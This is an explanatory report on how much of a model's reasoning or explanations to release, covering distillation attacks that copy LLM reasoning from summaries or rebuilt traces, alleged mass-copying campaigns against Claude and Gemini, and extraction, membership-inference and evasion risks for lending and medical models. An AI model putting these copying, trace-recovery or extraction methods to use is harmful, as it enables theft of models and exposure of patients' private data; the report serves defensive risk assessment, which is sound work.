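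Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) report in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that Google's Gemini also returns summaries, which they describe as the providers' compromise between transparency and protection against copying. In its brief *Adversarial Distillation*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, calls reasoning text a prime target for copying.

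### How a copy learns from reasoning text

Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Companies do it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. An attacker does it without permission, by sending a problem $x$ and collecting the reasoning $t$ and the answer $y$. Training then adjusts the copy $S$ to reduce

$$\ell=-\log p_S(t,y\mid x),$$

which makes the copy more likely to write the same reasoning followed by the same answer.

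Anthropic's guide gives the example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. A copy trained on only the answer, 21, learns a fact about two numbers. The reasoning shows repeated division, with remainders of 147, 21 and 0, which is a method that works for any pair. But Claude's visible reply explains the same method, so hiding the reasoning conceals only what the reply leaves out, such as failed attempts and checks.

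This kind of copying aims to reproduce the target model's ability, so researchers usually measure the copy's accuracy on test problems rather than its fidelity to the target. The approach predates the current dispute. *RECAST* traces it through Orca, which learned from stronger models' explanations in 2023, and s1 and LIMO, which used carefully selected reasoning text in 2025.

An attacker can improve the copy further with reinforcement learning. The copy attempts many problems with checkable answers, and training raises the probability of the kinds of attempts that succeeded. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation followed by reinforcement learning worked better than either alone, in models with up to three billion parameters.

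### How much reasoning adds to answers

In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) compared the options using DeepSeek-R1, which shows its full reasoning. They collected its replies to 10,000 problems and trained two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on different parts of those replies. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and JEEBench, a set of science and mathematics questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Another model wrote the summaries.

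| Training data | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.2% | 28.3% | 42.1% | 16.6% |
| Answers | 61.0% | 21.6% | 44.0% | 17.2% |
| Answers and summaries | 63.0% | 24.0% | 45.8% | 18.2% |
| Answers and full reasoning | 72.2% | 43.7% | 59.6% | 23.8% |

Training on full reasoning raised accuracy by 7 to 22 percentage points over training on answers alone. But the gain over the model the copier started with was sometimes much smaller. On MATH500, training on answers alone made Qwen worse, and training on full reasoning left it only one point better than it was originally. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers had already tuned it for that test. The benefit also depended on the task. On a coding test, Llama scored 9.8% after training on full reasoning, below the 13.1% it scored with no further training.

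### Whether summaries still allow copying

Reasoning summaries look safe to show if the attacker trains on them directly. When Zhang and colleagues targeted OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, a Qwen model trained on its answers and summaries scored 1.6% on JEEBench, while one trained on its answers alone scored 27.6%.

An attacker can instead use another model to expand each reply into a full-length solution, then train the copy on the expanded text. This text doesn't have to match the hidden reasoning. Zhang and colleagues trained the expanding model on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and got the following results.

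| Training data | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 6.3% |
| The same, with reasoning rebuilt from answers | 71.8% | 41.6% | 47.2% | 16.6% |
| The same, with reasoning rebuilt from answers and summaries | 76.0% | 43.7% | 52.4% | 19.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning and answers | 72.2% | 43.7% | 59.6% | 23.8% |

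The difference between the second and third rows, 2 to 5 percentage points, comes closest to isolating what the summary leaks. In every column except Qwen's on MATH500, most of the improvement over the first row did not require the summary. Collecting the 10,000 replies cost about $173.

The last row doesn't use GPT-5.4 mini, yet it matches or beats the rebuilt reasoning in three of the four columns. DeepSeek-R1 is about as good at these problems as GPT-5.4 mini, so an attacker who has it gains little from the target. When Zhang and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-R1 with a much weaker model, the rebuilt reasoning beat that model's own reasoning in three of four comparisons, by 5 to 12 points. Hiding reasoning therefore protects a provider most when its model is much better than the models whose reasoning is public.

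Reinforcement learning narrows the remaining gap between copies trained on rebuilt reasoning and copies trained on full reasoning. Javaheri and colleagues first tested this on an open model, whose full reasoning they had for comparison. A copy trained on expanded summaries at first did worse than one trained on the full reasoning, but after reinforcement learning it matched that copy on two harder mathematics tests. They got similar results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. For Gemini, they had no full reasoning to compare with.

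These experiments used only mathematics problems and a copy with three billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the large models a rival company would train. The expanded text also draws on both the answer and the summary, so the main comparison doesn't show how much the summary contributed. A provider could measure this by training copies on reasoning rebuilt with and without summaries, then giving each the same reinforcement learning. The test should also include a copy trained on the best openly available reasoning, to see whether an attacker needs the provider's model at all.

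Showing altered reasoning has not worked well either. Javaheri and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling, which changes the target model's text to make it worse training data. Even the mildest setting cut the target's accuracy by a tenth, and after reinforcement learning, a copy trained on the altered text was almost as good as one trained on unaltered text. They recommend looking for suspicious patterns across many queries. This is difficult because people also use each of the common copying methods for harmless purposes, as the Frontier Model Forum notes.

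Hiding the reasoning also works only if attackers cannot recover it. Researchers have recovered full reasoning from several closed models, although *RECAST* reports that the earlier methods no longer worked on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

### Reports of large-scale copying

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Those totals are a poor measure of how much reasoning text the companies sought. According to *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges and targeted coding and tool use. Anthropic says DeepSeek, with over 150,000 exchanges, asked Claude to write out reasoning, and Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning later in its campaign.

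Google reported a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to obtain Gemini's reasoning, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect outputs.

In its September report, Anthropic accuses seven companies and gives much larger numbers. The table covers the five companies for which the report gives totals. For most of those five, Anthropic doesn't say how many of the exchanges were meant to elicit reasoning.

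| Company | Period in 2026 | Alleged exchanges | Alleged use of Claude's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Training its Qwen models |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Training its models |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Collected for model training |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Training its GLM models |
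| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | None described |

The US government has made similar accusations. In April, a White House memo by Michael Kratsios accused actors based mainly in China of copying American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Kratsios also said that the copies lack the originals' full capabilities, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). In September, three federal agencies named six companies, five of which Anthropic had also accused, MeriTalk reports.

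Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, other companies' observations. The counts come from its own records. It competes with the companies it accuses, and it used the February announcement to argue for export controls on AI chips. The accusations may still be true, and the experiments show that the alleged method can work. But Anthropic doesn't measure how much Claude's reasoning improved any rival's model. Javaheri and colleagues note that similar allegations against DeepSeek in 2025 drew a rebuttal and later resurfaced. An analyst quoted by ASIS International said that such beliefs, "whether fully substantiated or not", shape US policy.

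### The case for showing reasoning

Reasoning text can help a user find the step where an answer went wrong. A developer whose program gives a bad result can see whether the model misread the question, used the wrong figure or made an arithmetic error. For some tasks a detailed answer is enough. For example, a mathematician can check a proof without seeing the failed attempts. The reasoning matters more when the answer is a bare recommendation, such as whether to approve a loan.

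A summary gives the user less to check. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* found that Claude's hidden reasoning was about five times as long as the summary. McCanna objects in *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic* that users may mistake the summary for the reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI also bill customers for all of the hidden reasoning.

Outside researchers lose more than ordinary users when they can see only a summary of a model's reasoning. If the summary leaves out a feature that influenced the answer, they can't tell whether the model or the summarizer omitted it. They also can't reliably count how often a model states its answer before deriving it. They can study open models such as DeepSeek-R1 instead, but their findings may not apply to the closed models that people use.

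### Membership inference through reasoning text

There is almost no evidence on whether reasoning text helps an attacker find out whose records trained a language model. Oksuz and colleagues collected 25 attacks that used eight kinds of explanation, none of which was a language model's reasoning. Published results from attacks that use LIME or counterfactuals are a poor substitute, because those attacks rely on numbers or distances that reasoning text doesn't contain.

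Zhang and colleagues warn that reasoning may include confidential instructions or private information from the conversation. Javaheri and colleagues cite a report that summaries of reasoning keep models from revealing memorized passwords and access keys. Revealing a password memorized in training leaks training data, but a few such cases don't show how often an attacker could identify a person's record.

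A provider could measure this by fine-tuning a model on a random half of a set of records and asking the same questions about every record. It would then run the best available membership attack three times: with answers alone, with summaries added, and with full reasoning added. Finally, it would compare the true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

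## Deciding what to release and to whom

An applicant, a loan officer, an auditor and a journalist may all ask the lender how its model works. They need different answers, and each could misuse different information. The lender therefore has to choose how much detail to give each of them, using its test results to judge how much each extra detail would help an attacker.

### Who asks for explanations

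A refused applicant wants to check that the lender used the right facts and to learn what would change the decision. She can post her letter online, and a rival can apply for a loan, so the lender should assume that attackers will see whatever it sends applicants.

A car dealer that arranges loans through the lender's software is a business customer. It sends thousands of genuine applications a month, which could hide an attempt to copy the model. But the lender knows who the dealer is and can forbid copying the model in the contract.

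An auditor has to test the lender's model on people who never applied. The lender can have an auditor sign a confidentiality agreement, but it can't do this with the public or take back what it publishes.

The lender's own staff don't all need the same access either. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* uses a loan example to argue for need-to-know access. In the example, a bank executive sees a customer's explanation only if the customer needs help with it, and developers look for faults using synthetic applications. Even a harmless-looking explanation can reveal something private. If it mentions 30 years of credit history, the executive can tell that the customer isn't young.

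### What each level of detail adds

| Level of detail | What the recipient gains | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons, such as "missed payments" | Facts to check and dispute | The names of some features |
| Top four features, in order | Which problem matters most | Slightly more about the model, and a shorter list of entries to falsify |
| Rounded weights | Roughly how much each feature counted | Approximate scores, and the weights of a simple model |
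| Full SHAP values | A complete breakdown of the score | The exact score, and often the whole of a simple model |
| Gradient | The effect of a very small change, which mainly interests developers | The direction of the boundary, and much faster copying of neural networks |
| Counterfactual | A change that would lead to approval | A point near the boundary, and possibly a false application that works |

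Ranking the four features adds less than five bits of information to an unordered list. Rounding has the same weakness as added noise. If the lender rounds SHAP values to the nearest 0.05 in the earlier two-feature example, an attacker can estimate the weight on income to within 20% from two applications whose incomes differ by €25,000, and to within 2% if they differ by €250,000.

Counterfactuals are hard to place in an order from least to most detailed. They are the most useful explanation for many applicants, and also among the most useful for someone copying the model. A gradient helps an attacker about as much, but an applicant can learn almost nothing from it, so the lender has little reason to send her one.

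### How much secrecy protects

Milli and colleagues, and Shokri, Strobel and Zick, see a conflict between explaining a model and protecting it. Their experiments support this for some explanations but not others. One gradient reveals a linear model's weights, but gradients revealed nothing useful about who was in the Adult training data. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that extra detail raises the risk when it preserves information an attack can use. The lender can't assume without testing that a vaguer explanation is safer or that a fuller one is dangerous.

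Zhong and colleagues argue that a company can explain each decision truthfully and still keep its model secret. They worry that companies unable to protect simple, readable models will choose opaque ones and explain them with unreliable approximations. They also read the law as requiring an explanation that reveals the model's actual reasoning, citing a 2022 statement by the CFPB's director. Regulation B requires less, and a list of four feature names can satisfy it without the extra conditions that FaithfulDefense adds. Zhong and colleagues object that importance scores don't show how a model combines its features. That criticism also fairly applies to feature names and is a good reason to consider adding a counterfactual.

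Another argument is that withholding explanations achieves little, because attackers can work them out for themselves. The CUTPURSE attacker did this by replacing LIME's bin edges with quartiles from their own records. But if the lender's form returned only decisions, running LIME with its usual 5,000 variants would take 250 accounts at 20 applications each. For a linear model, about 250 decisions can replace 15 counterfactuals, so an attacker would need 13 accounts instead of one, which would slow them down but probably not stop them. If the "substitute" attack in the lender's extraction test does as well as the one with real explanations, withholding explanations gives no protection against copying.

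Companies and governments also say that people would game a system they understood. The US tax authority, for example, keeps secret both the formula that helps it choose tax returns to audit and the scores that the formula produces. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that such fears are often exaggerated. In their analysis, disclosure causes harmful gaming only under certain conditions:

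- The model relies on an imperfect stand-in for what the decision maker wants to know.
- People can change that feature, and a better decision is worth the cost of doing so.
- The disclosure tells them something useful that they didn't already know.
- The change doesn't make them more deserving of the better decision.

Someone who learns that late payments lower her credit score and starts paying on time does not meet the last condition, because she has become a better credit risk. Cofone and Strandburg also think that a list of features without weights will rarely help people game a model. They point out that banks and credit bureaus already disclose features this way.

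Their argument is conceptual, and the lender's form is a difficult case for it. *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) lists false reporting as a gaming strategy. Cofone and Strandburg consider this a limited problem because decision makers can use verified data. But the lender accepts some entries without checking them and lets people try again. Hiding the weights wouldn't stop an applicant who enters favorable values in every field, so the lender would do better to verify the entries.

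Cofone and Strandburg also warn that decision makers may use the threat of gaming to hide bias or avoid paying for a better model. A lender that cites this threat should be able to name the feature people would falsify and explain why it can't verify that feature.

### What an auditor needs

The more the lender withholds from the public, the more people depend on auditors to find its mistakes. Explanations alone are a poor basis for an audit. Ferry and colleagues describe research in which explanations looked fair for an unfair model and discriminatory for a fair one.

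In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that every auditor should at least be able to query the model. Queries test the model that makes the decisions, which the training data alone can't identify because the same data could have produced many different models. Auditors can also test situations that haven't arisen yet, and reuse the test after the lender changes its model.

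Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test, which helps determine how much more access an auditor needs. The auditor starts with a presumption, such as that the model approves two groups at the same rate, and works out what evidence would overturn it. If the true approval rates are 80% and 76%, an auditor using the usual 5% significance level needs about 1,700 applicants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The public limit of 20 applications is far too low for that audit.

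*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. Queries can miss rare failures, and a developer who knows the test can correct the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw. The paper therefore recommends giving auditors access to the model's internals, code, training data and internal test results.

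Casper and colleagues suggest three ways to limit leaks. Auditors can run their analyses through an interface that doesn't let them copy the model, work at the developer's premises, or accept legal duties like those of financial auditors. The interface needs careful design, because some internal calculations could let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues also suggest a procedure for settling disputes over requests for such calculations.

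Much of their evidence concerns image and language models, which accept far more varied inputs than a form with 14 fields. Queries should answer most questions about whom the lender approves, but they can't show whether the lender obtained its training records lawfully. Cen and Alur accept that queries can't answer some questions, so the disagreement is mainly about how readily to grant further access. The lender can settle it by giving the auditor the access needed to answer the question at hand.

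### The lender's decision

Suppose the lender's model is a small neural network, so the lender could release any of these explanations. All figures in this example are invented. The table shows the best attack the lender found at each level of detail.

| Release, with the decision | Copy's fidelity after 100 requests | Members found at a 1% false-positive rate | Refusals turned into approvals within five tries |
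|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 84% | 1.1% | 12% |
| Names of four features | 84% | 1.1% | 16% |
| Four features, in order | 85% | 1.1% | 17% |
| SHAP values, rounded to 0.05 | 91% | 1.2% | 24% |
| Full SHAP values | 95% | 1.5% | 27% |
| Gradient | 96% | 1.6% | 28% |
| Unrestricted counterfactual | 93% | 1.3% | 41% |
| Four features in order, and a rounded counterfactual that changes only verified features | 88% | 1.2% | 17% |

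The margins of error are about two percentage points for fidelity, 0.3 for membership inference and three for evasion. Before running the tests, the lender decided to accept an increase of up to five points in fidelity or evasion, and no increase in membership inference beyond the margin of error. Setting these limits first kept the results from influencing them.

The ordered list passes on all three measures. Even rounded SHAP values fail on copying and evasion. The unrestricted counterfactual fails badly on evasion because the changes it lists for applicants are often to entries that nobody checks. Restricting it to verified features solves that problem, and rounding makes the model harder to copy.

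US law usually requires a lender only to name the main factors behind a refusal. An EU applicant refused by an automated system also needs to understand how the lender used her data, and the restricted counterfactual helps with that. If this release had failed the tests, the lender would still have owed her an explanation, so it would have had to verify more entries, change the model or find another explanation that met the legal standard.

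| Recipient | Release | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Refused US applicant | Up to four features, in order, and the credit score where the law requires it | A real application and an identity check |
| Refused EU applicant | The data used, the main reasons and one restricted counterfactual | The same |
| Car dealer | The applicant's letter, to pass on | A contract that forbids copying, and a limit based on the dealer's real sales |
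| Loan officer | The explanation for a case under appeal | Logged access |
| Developer | Full SHAP values and gradients | Synthetic applications only |
| Auditor | Scores and explanations for as many queries as the audit needs; weights and training data if the question requires them | Confidentiality, with sensitive material kept on the lender's premises |
| Public | The list of features, the source and dates of the training data, and error rates by group | A privacy check before publication |

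The entry on training data is based on Yoo's (2024) argument in *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI* that lists of variables and weights aren't enough for meaningful transparency. The lender can describe where its records came from without publishing any of them.

The biggest change is to the web form, which currently explains decisions on invented applications. Under the new policy, the form still gives anyone a provisional decision, but the lender explains decisions only on real applications. Genuine applicants lose little, and explanations become much harder to collect in bulk.

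The lender should repeat the relevant tests if any of the following happens:

- It retrains the model, or changes the features, the explanation method or the counterfactual generator.
- It releases a new output, such as the score, or raises a query limit.
- Researchers publish an attack that could beat the ones it tested.
- Its monitoring finds signs of copying, or people approved after several attempts default unusually often.
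- A year passes without a test.

### A medical model trained on patients

Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of 4,000 patients from its HIV clinic to predict who will develop kidney disease during treatment. Anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns that the person has HIV. Membership inference is therefore the hospital's main concern. Copying still matters, partly because an attacker can use a copy of the model for further membership attacks.

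A low average rate of leakage is less reassuring here than it is for the lender. An employer who has an employee's medical record might think there is a 20% chance that she attends the clinic. The employer could use an attack that finds 2% of members and wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members. If the attack flags her, the probability rises to 83%. Across the whole dataset, the attack would expose about 80 patients. It would also wrongly label some people as having HIV.

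Those 80 may not be typical patients. Ferry and colleagues report that explanations expose outliers and members of minority groups more than other people. The hospital should therefore set its limits for small groups and the most exposed individuals, as well as for the average.

Doctors need more detail than loan applicants do because they have to check whether a prediction rests on a faulty laboratory value. A doctor already has her patient's record, and the hospital can show her the full SHAP values inside its records system, log each request and block requests about patients she isn't treating. She can give the patient the main reasons in plain words. The hospital has no public form, so an outsider would need access to the system as well as the patient's record.

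Another hospital that buys the model is a riskier recipient than the lender's car dealer, because it has thousands of medical records it could test against the model. It should get full explanations only if the membership tests show no measurable leakage to an attacker with that many records. Nobody outside the clinic should get explanations that contain real patients' records, and the hospital shouldn't publish a simple model that imitates the original, because it couldn't withdraw the imitation later.

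When a model reads scans, its explanations may reveal the patient's image. Oksuz and colleagues describe attacks by Xuejun Zhao and colleagues that reconstructed images more accurately from a prediction and a heat map than from the prediction alone. Heat maps for several possible classes improved the reconstructions further. A hospital should protect stored heat maps as carefully as the scans.

The hospital can also train the model on patients with and without HIV, so that membership in the training data reveals only that someone was a patient there. This works only if the model remains accurate for the patients who need it.

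Private training is the other main option. With a privacy budget $\varepsilon$ of 1, and ignoring $\delta$, a flag can multiply the odds of membership by at most 2.7. The employer's 20% suspicion could then rise to about 40% at most. But a less accurate model may miss patients whose kidneys are failing, so the hospital must weigh that harm against the privacy gained. If private training reduces accuracy too much, the hospital can keep the ordinary model and show its explanations only to the doctors treating each patient.
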